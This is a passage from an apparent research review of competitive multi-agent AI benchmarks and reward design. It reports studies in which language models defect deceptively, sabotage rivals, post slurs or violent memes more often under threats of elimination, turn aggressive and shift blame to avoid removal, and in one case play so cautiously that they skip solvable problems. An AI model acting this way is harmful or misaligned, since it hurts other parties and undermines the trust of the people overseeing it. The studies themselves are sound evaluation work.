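The organisers conclude that ratings reflected strategy fairly well in the first two games, a mixture of strategy and rule-following in Codenames, and mostly the ability to survive other players' errors in Secret Mafia. The top-rated small model in Secret Mafia made an error in only 4 of its 130 games, but other players made errors in 129 of them, and 61 ended on such an error. Games cut short in this way lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with 8 to 12 in a normal game, so hardly any players had time to deceive or detect anyone.

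A few unreliable agents can cause much of this. One of the five highest-rated small models in Secret Mafia made errors in 111 of its 132 games. Each game has six players, so an agent's errors also spoil the game for five others.

In Codenames, a team's rating also depended on its partner's reliability. In2AI's model won about 39 of its 69 games, and other players' illegal clues ended 34 of the 69. If all 34 had counted as wins, the model would have won only about 5 of the 31 games without errors, which seems too few for one of the best agents. Some of the illegal clues probably came from its own teammates and made it lose.

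Errors seem to have affected the Colonel Blotto results less, but only at the top of the table. The three best small models made no game-ending errors in 446 games, and their opponents' errors decided just six of those. The fourth-ranked model, Corleone, won about 73 of its 183 games, but 71 of those wins came from opponents' invalid moves, so it won only about 2 of the 112 games that both players completed properly. The fifth-ranked model forfeited 77 of its 79 games. Although the overall error rate was only 8.5%, results in the middle of the table mostly reflected which models could format a move correctly.

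The zero for the Prisoner's Dilemma needs similar care, as *MINDGAMES* acknowledges. An agent whose output makes no sense cooperates by default, so a rival that defects against it gets the highest payoff. As a rule of thumb for other contests, the organisers suggest that a high rating indicates robustness to other players' failures more than strategic skill if more than about 30% of games contain errors and the typical failed game ends before half its normal length.

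### Winning by making the others lose

The Prisoner's Dilemma in *MINDGAMES* also shows how a rating can reward harm to rivals. In each of five rounds, every player chooses separately whether to cooperate with or defect against each of the two others. Two players who cooperate with each other get 3 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The player with the most points at the end wins, and all players tied for first count as winners.

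If all three players cooperate throughout, each finishes with 30 points and a reward of +1. If one of them instead defects against both others in the last round, it finishes with 34 points and they finish with 27. Its reward is still +1, but theirs falls to −1. A player that trusts the others to cooperate therefore has no reason to defect within the game, but it does have a reason under the rating, because beating two equally rated players raises a TrueSkill rating more than tying with them. Oesterheld described this problem in tournaments that reward players by rank.

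At least one team, RLGaming, prepared for it by giving its agent built on GPT-5 prompts that recommended deceptive strategies, such as cooperating early to build trust and defecting later. The developers chose that approach, so it doesn't show that a language model would respond to the rating this way unprompted.

Other teams changed the reward during training. In2AI's eight-billion-parameter model came first in the combined ranking for the three games other than Secret Mafia, in both the small-model and unlimited-size divisions. In Colonel Blotto, its developers rewarded the fraction of rounds won, not just wins and losses, and they gave a good move less credit if the agent went on to lose the game. They also chose training opponents carefully and penalised invalid moves, so the ranking cannot show how much the reward contributed.

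Only one result from the competition measures risk-taking directly. In Codenames, a team loses immediately if one of its players picks the "assassin" word. Team GB trained a small neural network to play, then trained it further to imitate a language model's choices. The share of games lost to the assassin fell from 12.6% to 6.9%, while the win rate rose from 44.8% to 52.9%. The drop in assassin losses is large enough to account for most of the extra wins, so in this case the network had been losing games by taking risks.

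### Sabotage in Minecraft

*PillagerBench* (Schipper, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) required agents to choose between scoring points and stopping the other team from scoring. In Mushroom War, one of its two Minecraft games, two teams of two have two minutes to collect mushrooms, each from its own area. Each mushroom is worth a point, and the team with more points wins. Mushrooms grow back only while the team keeps its area fairly clear of slime blocks. A team can also raid the other team's area to destroy mushrooms or dump slime. The agents received the objective and a description of the game before playing, so they knew that a raid earned no points by itself.

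With only two teams, a raid helps if it lowers the rival's score by more points than the raiders could have collected at home in the same time.

Schipper and colleagues wrote four scripted opponents that all farmed their own area and differed in their raids. The aggressive script destroyed mushrooms and placed slime, the balanced one only destroyed mushrooms, the "slimy" one only placed slime, and the passive one never raided. When they played one another, the passive script scored the most points. The slimy script scored fewer but won nearly as often. The two that destroyed mushrooms took the most points from their rivals but collected few themselves. Schipper and colleagues suggest that destroying mushrooms takes time and may leave loose mushrooms for the other team to pick up.

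Language models showed a similar trade-off. Schipper and colleagues tested three models, using the same planning system, against scripted opponents in Mushroom War and in a second game about growing and cooking food. The models are now old, and the averages below combine both games.

| Model | Points scored | Points taken from the rival | Average margin | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.05 | 1.55 | −1.16 | 46% |
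| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.10 | 1.00 | −2.60 | 40% |
| o3-mini | 7.91 | 2.44 | −5.50 | 36% |

Of the models tested, o3-mini did the most to hold back its rivals but won least often. Compared with GPT-4o, it took about 0.9 more points from the other team and scored 5.1 fewer. Schipper and colleagues conclude that it concentrated on sabotage at the expense of its own score.

Slowness may also have lowered o3-mini's score, since it took 25 seconds to produce each response and the game did not wait. But it usually wrote its first plan before the game began and needed another response only about once in every three games. By the formula Schipper and colleagues give for waiting time, it lost around 9 of the 120 seconds, or about 8% of the game, while its score was 39% below GPT-4o's. Weaker plans, faulty code or a preference for sabotage could explain the rest. Nobody measured how long each model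 spent raiding, so the results don't show which explanation is right.

Even the average margin can be higher when an agent wins no more often. Schipper and colleagues let the GPT-4o system practise for five games against one script, then tested it against that script and against others. In Mushroom War, its average margin was +0.33 against the familiar opponent and −3.65 against unfamiliar ones, but it won 33% of the time in both cases. Its margin against the familiar opponent was positive despite so few wins because it won by more than it lost by. An organiser who ranked agents by margin would have reported a clear improvement, although the equal win rates could be a coincidence because there were only about 15 games against familiar opponents.

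### Paying for every decision

MiniHedgemony subtracted penalties directly from the agents' reward, and the agents became passive. *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) charges for actions in a way that should discourage fewer good attempts. In its programming contest, USACOArena, each agent has a fixed budget of credits and 12 problems to solve. Harder problems are worth more points, and a partly correct program earns none.

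Agents spend credits on hints, test runs and the text they generate, which is charged at a rate based on the model's market price. The organisers can also charge for time, but they switched this charge off when comparing models from different companies because network delays would have made it unfair. An agent that uses up its budget has to stop. Penalties for wrong submissions don't count against the budget, only towards the total credits spent, which the organisers use to break ties.

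An agent that scores 16 points after many wrong submissions therefore ranks above one that scores 15 without a mistake, as long as both stay within budget. The penalty for a wrong answer matters only in a tie. Otherwise, an attempt can hurt an agent's rank only by using budget that the agent could have spent on another problem. If the agent has no better use for its credits, even an attempt with a small chance of success is worth making.

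The agents had the information to work this out. Their prompt gave the rules without recommending a strategy, and they saw their credits, their score and the leaderboard at every turn.

Zhou and colleagues ran four contests five times each. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on average in all four, and GPT-5-Codex came second. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted many problems and failed more attempts, while GPT-5-Codex missed chances to score because it attempted only problems where its confidence was high. In the hardest contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 14.6 points and GPT-5-Codex 3.0, out of a possible 54.

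GPT-5-Codex was passive. Zhou and colleagues think its strategy held it back, rather than its ability, since it reached 29 points in its best runs, about twice what the leading agents usually averaged. This is some evidence for their view, but any agent's best runs score higher than its average. A fairer test would compare the best runs of both models, or give GPT-5-Codex the problems it skipped and see how many it could solve.

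The comparison also can't show that the charge made GPT-5-Codex cautious, because both models faced the same charge and behaved differently. The caution may come from its training. To measure the charge's effect, a researcher would run the same model with and without the charge, keep the budget large enough that neither run exhausts it, and count the problems the model attempts at each difficulty level.

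## Telling language models that they are competing: experiments on risk and hostility

Researchers can test how a stated incentive affects a language model by giving the same model different prompts, without retraining it. It was unclear whether the models in FM-Bench knew the scoring formula, but the studies below put the rules or the stakes into the prompt. If the model's behaviour changes, it may have inferred that a riskier choice brings a higher reward, but it may also be reacting to words such as "zero-sum" or playing the kind of character the prompt describes.

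### A race in which every round favours the unsafe move

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play a simplified race between two companies developing AI. In each round, both companies simultaneously choose safe or unsafe development. A safe move advances a company by 1 and an unsafe move by 1.5. Each company also earns points for the round.

| Own move | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
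|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

Whatever the rival does, the unsafe move earns 1.4 points more in that round. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one, so it averages nine. The company that is ahead at the end gets 100 points, or 50 if the two are level. But the winner, or each company in a tie, may then suffer a setback that wipes out all its points. The probability of a setback is

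q = r × (rounds played unsafe / all rounds),

where r is a maximum risk of 0.10, 0.60 or 0.90 that the players know in advance. A company that finishes behind keeps its round points and faces no setback.

If both companies always play safe, each earns 9 + 50 = 59 points in a race of average length. If both always play unsafe, each earns 18 + 50 = 68 points but keeps them only with probability 1 − r.

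| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 59 | 61.2 |
| 0.60 | 59 | 27.2 |
| 0.90 | 59 | 6.8 |

The game separates local from overall reward because the risk level changes only the overall reward. The unsafe move earns the same extra 1.4 points at all three risk levels, so a player trying to maximize only round points would always choose it, but one trying to maximize the expected total has reason to become more careful as the risk rises.

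An unsafe move can be the better choice, though. Against a rival that always plays safe, one unsafe move in nine rounds is enough to win the whole prize. The player then has 8 + 2.4 + 100 = 110.4 points, and even at the highest risk level the chance of a setback is only 0.9 / 9 = 10%. Its expected score is about 99 points, compared with 59 if it always plays safe and about 12 if it always plays unsafe. The share of unsafe moves alone therefore cannot show whether a player was reckless.

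### How the models and people raced

Seven models each played 30 races against copies of themselves, ten at each risk level. Pham and colleagues compared them with 340 people from an earlier experiment by Domingos and Han. Over the first five rounds, people played unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. Pham and colleagues also report how often five of the models played unsafe at each risk level over whole races.

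| Model | Risk 0.10 | Risk 0.60 | Risk 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The two GPT models hardly responded to the risk. GPT-5-nano was cautious even when a setback was unlikely, and GPT-5.4-nano chose the unsafe move about half the time at every level of risk. The Gemini models became more careful as the risk rose, but they still chose the unsafe move in more than half of their decisions at the highest level, where it badly hurt both companies.

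Claude Opus 5 played unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Its average unsafe rate of 33% implies that it mostly played safe at the middle level too. At each level, its usual choice was the better of the two options in the earlier table. The model faced a copy of itself, so both sides tended to choose the same option. Its choices fit the overall reward well, but they don't show whether it calculated the totals or followed a simpler rule, such as playing safe whenever the stated risk looked high.

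People varied much more than any one model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds into eleven recurring patterns, all of which occurred among people. Three patterns covered 95% of GPT-5-nano's records, and two covered all of Claude Opus 5's. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, at 54%, but about half of its records fitted none of the patterns, so a similar average is poor evidence that a model plays like a person.

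In the original human experiment, a rival's previous move was the best predictor of what people did next, and people who had fallen behind were more likely to play unsafe. The experiment found no clear difference in how people played at the two higher risk levels, so they may have been reacting to each other more than to the size of the risk.

### A harmful strategy that also earns less

*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) presents a game in which the risky choice is nearly always a bad bet, unlike the AI race, where a player can sometimes gain by taking a risk. A model acts as an investor on a simulated social network. In each round it reads about a news event, then chooses a meme to post and a community to post it in. It earns karma, the network's approval points. Some memes are harmful, for example those that contain slurs or call for violence.

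A meme with base value b earns 6b if the model posts it in the right community. If the meme is harmful, moderators remove it 30% of the time, and it then earns nothing and costs the model 4b. A harmful meme therefore earns an average of

0.7 × 6b − 0.3 × 4b = 3b,

half as much as a harmless one with the same base value. Harmful memes have slightly higher base values on average, at 850 against 757 for funny harmless ones, but this doesn't make up the difference. At those values a harmful meme earns 5,100 or loses 3,400, for an average of 2,550, while a funny one reliably earns about 4,540. Sakib and colleagues compared the best harmful and best funny meme for each of 98 events, and the harmful one had the lower expected value every time. The prompt warned the models that harmful memes might be removed, but did not tell them how the game valued those memes.

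Ten models played with an ordinary prompt and with a high-pressure one, which raised the karma target to 50,000, threatened to eliminate a model that missed it, and blamed the model for a run of poor results. All ten chose harmful memes more often under pressure, by an average of 14.8 percentage points. GPT-5.1's rate, for instance, rose from 39% to 61%.

A threat of elimination can make a gamble sensible, as it was for the trailing agent in the shooting game, because a model that can no longer reach the target with harmless memes has little to lose. But at the average values, a successful harmful post earns only about 12% more than a funny one, so few positions would justify the risk. The models also chose harmful memes more often from the start of the game, not only after falling behind.

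The exact size of the increase is uncertain. Sakib and colleagues report using 98 events, and they calculate their margins of error from 98 choices per condition. But GPT-5.1's 39.13% cannot be a share of 98 choices. It matches 9 out of 23, so the percentages may be based on fewer than 98 choices. However, all ten models moved in the same direction, which is unlikely to be chance.

### Did the harmful strategy really do worse?

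Sakib and colleagues then put all ten models into one tournament, where they could see each other's karma and earned less if they crowded into the same community. The table shows the top four and the bottom two. The last column is a model's average gain per round divided by the standard deviation of its gains, so a higher number means steadier returns.

| Model | Harmful choices | Final karma | Steadiness |
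|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 74,309 | 2.27 |
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 71,752 | 1.11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23% | 68,781 | 2.44 |
| Mistral Large | 50% | 54,465 | 0.72 |
| Gemma3-12B | 88% | 39,939 | 0.35 |
| Gemma3-27B | 92% | 32,465 | 0.27 |

The models that chose the most harmful memes earned the least karma, and their returns were the least stable. Sakib and colleagues also estimated that nine of the ten models would have finished with more karma if they had replaced every harmful meme with a funny one.

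The ranking alone is weaker evidence, because the models differ in more than how often they choose harmful memes. The two Gemma models also understood the news events less well than most of the others when they played alone. In these solo games, every model chose more harmful memes under pressure, but four of the ten finished with higher returns. Gemma3-12B chose harmful memes in about 90% of rounds under pressure and still had the third-highest return of all 20 combinations of model and prompt.

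The scoring formula is the best reason to think that the harmful strategy was a mistake, but it also means that Sakib and colleagues built that result into the game. Their experiment can show that models choose badly under these rules, but not that harmful posts lose money on real platforms.

They also conclude that punishment failed to deter the models, because the tournament models chose harmful memes 63% of the time after a removal and 35% otherwise. This comparison is misleading because models that often choose harmful memes have more of them removed, so the gap would appear even if a removal had no effect on a model's next choice.

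### Hostility in a debate for survival

*The Hunger Game Debate* measured hostility in what models wrote rather than in the moves they chose. Four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4) worked on a task together over several rounds, each reading the others' proposals. In the competitive version, the prompt described the discussion as a zero-sum game with one winner and warned that the loser would be removed from the platform. The prompt also told the models that completing the task came first.

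The tasks were difficult search questions, research proposals and persuasive essays. Another language model rated each answer for aggressiveness and three other behaviours, including exaggerated claims about the answer's merits. In the table, "correctness" is the share of right answers for the search questions and a fact-checking score for the other two tasks. "Drift" is the share of cases in which answers moved away from the topic over the rounds.

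| Task | Condition | Aggressiveness | Correctness | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search questions | Ordinary debate | 0.08 | 0.24 | 15% |
| | Threat of removal | 0.31 | 0.20 | 30% |
| | Threat and fair judge | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0% |
| Research proposals | Ordinary debate | 0.06 | 0.28 | 25% |
| | Threat of removal | 1.59 | 0.10 | 17% |
| | Threat and fair judge | 0.18 | 0.21 | 5% |
| Persuasive essays | Ordinary debate | 0.14 | 0.50 | 15% |
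| | Threat of removal | 1.17 | 0.26 | 81% |
| | Threat and fair judge | 0.62 | 0.36 | 9% |

The competitive prompt made the models more aggressive on every task, but much more so on the two without a single right answer. It lowered correctness, though only slightly on the search questions. The models drifted off topic much more in the essays but less in the research proposals.

Part of the rise in aggressiveness may be ordinary argument. Presenting a rival's idea as incomplete or inferior counts as aggression in the rating, and a debater who is told that only one proposal can win has good reason to do that. The lower fact-checking scores are harder to excuse, because false claims make a proposal worse whoever wins.

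The fair judge was another language model, which scored the proposals after each round and pointed out their weaknesses. It reduced aggressiveness on all three tasks and partly restored the fact-checking scores, but it halved the share of right answers on the search questions. The researchers suggest that it discouraged the speculative guesses these questions require. The judge rated how accurate an answer seemed and how confident it sounded, which might well penalise a correct guess.

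The researchers also tried a biased judge, which praised a favoured model whatever that model wrote. The models flattered this judge more, but they were still less aggressive than with no judge. Some of the fair judge's effect may therefore come from having a judge rather than from the judge's fairness.

In another version, the models voted after each round to eliminate the worst proposal. The win rates correspond to 75 debates on essays and 63 on research proposals. The proposals were less aggressive than under the threat alone, scoring 0.69 for essays and 0.31 for research proposals. Some of the rivalry appeared in the votes instead. In the essay debates, the rating for blaming others to save oneself rose from 0.08 in the first round to 0.42 in the third.

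### Giving up points to hold a rival back

A model loses nothing directly by using aggressive language. Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) tested in *neuralFOMO* whether models would accept a loss to keep a rival down, as a contestant ranked against others might. They gave eight models, which are now old, a choice of four options like these.

| Option | Own points | Rival's points | Lead |
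|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| D | −3 | −5 | 2 |

A model that cares only about its own points should choose A, while one that wants to be ahead should choose B, which gives up one point to take five from the rival. Options C and D are worse than B for both purposes, because the model gives up more points without increasing its lead. A model would have reason to choose them only if it wanted to lower the rival's score.

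Each model first chose an option. The researchers then told it that it was slightly or far ahead of its rival, or slightly or far behind, and let it change its choice. Finally, they told it what the rival had supposedly chosen and let it change again. Pairing each of eight models with seven possible rivals in 16 situations produced 896 conversations for each of three sets of options.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose B every time with the options above. Qwen3-30B first chose A, then switched to C after its rival made an aggressive move. It gave up four points to get ahead, although it could have gained the same lead by choosing B and giving up only one. Llama 4 Maverick showed the most envy-like behaviour. In a second set of options, it moved towards choices that heavily penalised the rival, even when it lost points itself.

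Ramamoorthy and colleagues label the models partly by the reasons the models gave. Mistral Small also reliably chose B, citing fairness, and they call it cooperative. They call Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 ethical but rigid, and note that the same choice gave those models a lead. The researchers' scores are also hard to interpret. The "self-first" score rises as a model gives up more of its own points, and they describe the set of options above as having a constant gap, although the lead changes from −2 to 2.

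The design also doesn't show why a model switched its answer. In every conversation, the model was told that it was ahead or behind, so there is no neutral group for comparison, and a model may change its answer simply because it is asked again. The prompt described the exercise as an evaluation out of 100 points, which could reasonably be read to mean that rank mattered. In that case, B was the right choice rather than a sign of envy.

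### Payoff, wording or role?

Sakib and colleagues ran the most direct test of which part of a competitive prompt matters. They gave GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-32B the same 33 events and changed one element of the prompt at a time, collecting 1,089 choices.

| Change to the prompt | Change in harmful choices, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Told to pursue karma aggressively | −2.0 | −12.2 to 8.2 |
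| Threatening language only | −3.0 | −10.1 to 3.0 |
| Karma target doubled, no elimination | −1.0 | −10.2 to 8.2 |
| Elimination rule added, in calm language | +9.2 | 1.0 to 17.3 |
| Aggressive wording added to the elimination rule | +2.0 | −7.1 to 11.1 |

The elimination rule was the only single change with a clear effect, which suggests that the models responded more to the consequences described in the prompt than to its tone. The evidence is modest because the interval for that rule only just excludes zero. In an earlier test with the same three models, adding the rule to a higher target raised harmful choices by 20 points, but then adding a history of losses lowered them by 15, which should not happen if pressure simply accumulates.

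A model can also respond to the elimination rule without responding to the payoff. Elimination gave the models a reason to want more karma, but harmful memes were a poor way to get it. When Sakib and colleagues raised the chance of removal from 30% to 50% and told the models, harmful choices did not fall. With a neutral prompt, they went from 30% to 36%, a difference that could be due to chance. The models usually recognized the memes as harmful. When shown 92 of them outside the game, they called 81 harmful.

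A wish to survive does not explain the models' choices well. In another test, the models advised a client under the same pressure, and they recommended harmful memes 9 points more often than they had chosen them when investing for themselves. They may have assumed that provocative posts attract attention, and acted on that assumption when a target seemed important.

In the AI race, Pham and colleagues found that wording could affect play even when the payoffs stayed the same. They had a small Qwen model play the game with different stories, using the letters P and Q in place of "safe" and "unsafe". The choice of story changed the share of unsafe moves by up to 34 percentage points when P meant safe but made no difference when Q did, a pattern that no strategy based on the payoffs could explain.

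The Qwen model probably did not understand the game well enough to play it strategically. In a separate test with 685 answers, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. The seven models in the main comparison did not take this test. Claude Opus 5's choices suggest that some of them may have understood the game much better, but the experiment does not establish this.

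An assigned role had the largest effect. Pham and colleagues added a sentence describing the company's executive, in six versions ranging from very cautious to very fond of risk. Moving from the first to the last raised the share of unsafe moves by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. For Gemini 3 Flash, the share rose by 63 points, whereas raising the maximum risk from 0.10 to 0.90 lowered it by 46. Among people, by contrast, willingness to gamble in a test before the race had almost no relation to how they then played. The sentence seems to act as an instruction rather than reveal a preference the model already had.

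The hostility in *The Hunger Game Debate* may come from the prompt's resemblance to a familiar kind of story in which contestants turn on one another. This is a serious alternative explanation, because the prompt combines a zero-sum rule, a single winner and a threat of removal. The judges changed the feedback but not the prompt. Separating the causes would require one version with a single winner and no removal, and another that states the same rules without the language of survival.

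The models' own explanations are unlikely to establish why they behaved as they did. After the debates, the researchers told each model once that it had won and once that it had lost, whatever the real result, and asked what had made it compete too hard. o3 blamed the rules 7% of the time when told it had won and 86% of the time when told it had lost. Claude Opus 4 showed the opposite pattern, blaming the rules 42% of the time when told it had won and 2% when told it had lost.

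## Principles proposed for designing the rewards, and how well each is supported

Researchers have proposed several rules for designing rewards that do not encourage bad attacks. Proofs or controlled experiments support a few of them. Most of the others come from people who found a flaw in a reward and advised others to check for it.

### Rank agents by the objective

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) review the rewards researchers have used to train self-driving cars. They condense the advice of two standard textbooks to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". In a competitive benchmark, that means ranking agents by wins or final results and listing kills, damage and interim places separately, as Hawili and colleagues do.

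The separate counts can help explain why an agent won or lost. For high-risk aggression, the most useful figures would be how many attacks an agent made and how often they succeeded, when it was ahead and when it was behind. Neither the 2025 Generals.io project nor FM-Bench reported these.

*Causal Reward World Models* (2026) measured how often a reward let agents score highly while failing the task, using rewards that two automated systems had written for 20 tasks with robot hands. This happened with 10.4% of one system's rewards and 4.7% of the other's. The robots had no opponents, so these figures may not apply to contests.

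The official objective can also be faulty. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), two of the researchers watched videos of simulated robots trained to walk or crawl. Of 67 trained policies, nine earned at least 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and all nine moved unnaturally. Scripted robots that hopped backwards or rocked in place scored about as well. Watching videos can also miss problems such as excessive force, which is hard to see. One robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

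A win is harder to fake than a score for walking, but in Secret Mafia many wins came from other players' errors. *MINDGAMES* therefore reports who caused the errors alongside the ratings. Ranking by wins still leaves players with incentives to gamble and to harm rivals. Oesterheld's proposal for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which uses two separate groups, mainly addresses the incentive to harm rivals.

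### Add learning signals that cancel or fade

When wins are too rare to learn from, the best-supported addition is a potential-based reward, because it has been proven to leave the best policies unchanged. Few driving researchers had used one. Knox and colleagues found that 13 of 19 driving papers added rewards for behaviour such as staying in the middle of the lane or passing other cars. They examined eight of the 13 closely, and none offered any guarantee that the added rewards were safe.

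The alternative is to phase the added rewards out. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, did this with simulated humanoid and four-legged robots in games such as sumo wrestling and penalty kicks. A win earned 1,000 points and a loss −1,000. An untrained humanoid cannot even stand, so it would almost never win by chance. The researchers therefore began with rewards for basic skills and set the reward at step t to

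r_t = α_t s_t + (1 − α_t) R,

where s_t is the reward for basic skills and R is the reward for the result, which arrives only at the last step. The weight α_t fell steadily to zero over the first 500 rounds of training, or 1,000 for penalty kicks. This usually took up 10–15% of the training, and for the rest only the result counted.

For comparison, they trained other agents that received both rewards in full throughout. They tested the two kinds against each other at intervals, 800 games each time, and the agents with the phase-out won clearly more often. In sumo, the agents that kept the added rewards learned only to stand and move towards the centre. The goalkeeper learned to stay upright but not to make saves. The kicker carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it, and a goalkeeper trained with the phase-out easily stopped this.

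The size of the rewards may explain this. A humanoid earned 5 points for each step it stayed upright. With a discount factor of 0.995 per step, staying upright for the next 200 steps was worth about 630 points, while a win at the end of them was worth about 370.

The experiment supports removing such rewards, but it doesn't show how quickly to remove them or whether a potential-based reward would have worked better. Bansal and colleagues also kept two event rewards. A goalkeeper who prevented a goal earned 500 extra points for touching the ball and another 500 for being upright at the end, because these bonuses made its play look more realistic. Suppose a cautious goalkeeper prevents 80% of goals but never earns either bonus. It averages 0.8 × 1,000 − 0.2 × 1,000 = 600 points. A goalkeeper that earns both bonuses with every save would average more than that if it prevented 54% of goals.

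There are now other ways to get an early signal. The 2026 Generals.io agent began training with the two bases close together, so it could learn from wins and losses alone.

### Calculate the risk before training

Before training anything, a designer can work out which risks a reward makes worthwhile. Knox and colleagues include this among eight checks. In the journal version (2023), they treat failing any of the first five as a fault in the reward and failing any of the last three as a warning.

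| Check | What to look for | Result in driving research |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Points for behaviour that is only a means to a good result | 13 of 19 papers |
| Preferences | A worse outcome that earns more than a better one | 7 of 9 rewards gave more for crashing halfway than for staying parked |
| Risk | Risks that pay under the reward but that people would reject | All 9 rewards |
| Loopholes | Bad behaviour that earns points | One mild case, a racing car that always kept to the middle of the track |
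| Missing outcomes | Something that matters but has no effect on the reward | All 10 rewards |
| Double counting | Two terms that measure the same outcome | Not counted |
| Trial and error | Adjusting the reward until the agent behaves well | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | Missing details of the reward, discount factor, endings or time step | 9 of 10 papers |

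The risk check compares three outcomes: a safe choice, a gamble that succeeds and a gamble that fails. If G is the total reward for each, the designer solves

G(safe) = p G(success) + (1 − p) G(failure)

for p, which is the break-even probability. In one of their examples, arriving earns 10 points, staying parked −5 and crashing −10. Then p is 0.25, so driving is worthwhile even if three trips in four end in a crash. If trips are 1 km long and crashes happen halfway, the car needs to travel only 0.83 km per crash.

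The strictest of the nine driving rewards belonged to LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system for driving through crowds. It deducts 0.1 points for each tenth of a second, another 0.1 for each acceleration, and 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) for a collision at v metres per second. By the researchers' assumptions, a successful 40-metre drive earns about −31 points, waiting until time runs out −120 and crashing halfway −516. The break-even probability is 0.82, so a drive with an 18% chance of crashing is acceptable. (The −516 seems to leave out the v² term. With that term, a crash earns about −2,340 and the acceptable chance falls to 4%, which still allows about one crash per kilometre.)

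Knox and colleagues estimate that even this reward would favour a driver that crashes 2,000 times as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17. The comparison is rough because it counts only human crashes reported to the police and multiplies the usual rate for that age by 37 to allow for alcohol. One of the nine rewards came from a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply. But the gap is so large that better estimates probably wouldn't close it.

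One objection is that a realistic crash penalty could teach an agent early in training never to move. The worry is reasonable, since Sony AI's early racing agents braked or gave way too readily. The researchers suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its full value as the driving improves.

The same calculation applies to later driving rewards. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives 100 points for arriving and deducts 50 for a collision. If a parked car earns zero and we ignore the rewards given at each step, the break-even probability is 50 / 150, or 0.33. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving and deducts 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, so the break-even probability is 15 /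 40, or 0.375. Neither reward is strict on its own, but both papers present training methods meant to limit risk, so the reward may not be the only restraint on the agent.

Adding risk terms to the reward can reduce crashes. In *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025), a reward with a full set of these terms lowered the collision rate in dense traffic from 61.9% to 38.8%, which is still far from safe.

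*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turned the check on preferences into a score between −1 and 1 that measures how closely a reward's ranking of outcomes agrees with a person's. Muslimani and colleagues then asked 11 practitioners to tune eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander. Agents trained with the resulting rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the practitioners had seen the score, and 20% if they had not. The groups were very small. The published figures imply that in the group of five without the score, one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four people's rewards almost never did. Even with the score, practitioners adjusted their weights 44 times on average.

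A reward can rank single outcomes correctly and still encourage too much risk. For example, crashing ranks below parking, and parking below arriving, whether the penalty for a crash is one point or a million. To check for this, people also have to compare gambles. The 2025 version of the score allows this because it compares distributions of outcomes.

The right break-even probability is easier to set in a contest than in driving, where whoever designs the rewards has to decide how many crashes are acceptable. In a contest, it follows from the chances of winning with and without the attack, though the designer still has to estimate those chances for agents that are ahead, level and behind.

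### Check totals and count each gain once

A reward term with the right sign can still do harm if it is too large. Singh says this of the lock bonus in Territory Paint Wars, which helped push the reported totals as far as ±10,000. A term's sign can also be misleading, since kills had a negative weight in OpenAI Five's reward table but still earned a net positive reward.

A designer can catch both problems by adding up everything that an event earns, then totalling the reward for whole matches, such as a cautious win and a loss with many kills. Knox and colleagues suggest a similar test for loopholes, in which the designer edits a recorded run just enough to remove bad behaviour, then compares the total rewards of the two versions. If the original earns more, the reward probably has a loophole.

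The totals depend on how the agent plays, so the designer has to repeat the check during training. After Singh repaired the reward, the agent earned between 5 and 30 points per game, of which winning contributed only 1. The agent could still learn to win because the points for tiles closely matched the objective. If those points had been for kills, the same proportions could have produced a reckless agent.

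Double counting can make totals grow unnoticed. In a driving reward, a collision penalty and a charge for repairs both punish damage to the car. Knox and colleagues would split the collision penalty into harm to people, damage to other objects and repairs, and count the repairs only once. A shooting game can have the same problem if it rewards both the damage from each hit and the resulting kill.

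The evidence for this rule is weaker because Singh never tested the repeated lock bonus separately from the other faults. Overlap can also be useful, as with Gran Turismo Sophy's layered collision penalties, so it makes sense to treat double counting as a sign of a possible fault.

### Test against unfamiliar opponents

Singh recommends testing agents against a fixed outside opponent throughout self-play. At one stage, an agent trained without scaled inputs had won 97–100% of its recent self-play games, but it finished with a 12.6% win rate against an opponent that moved at random. Across the ten runs with all the fixes, the win rate in self-play correlated at only 0.47 with the win rate against the random opponent.

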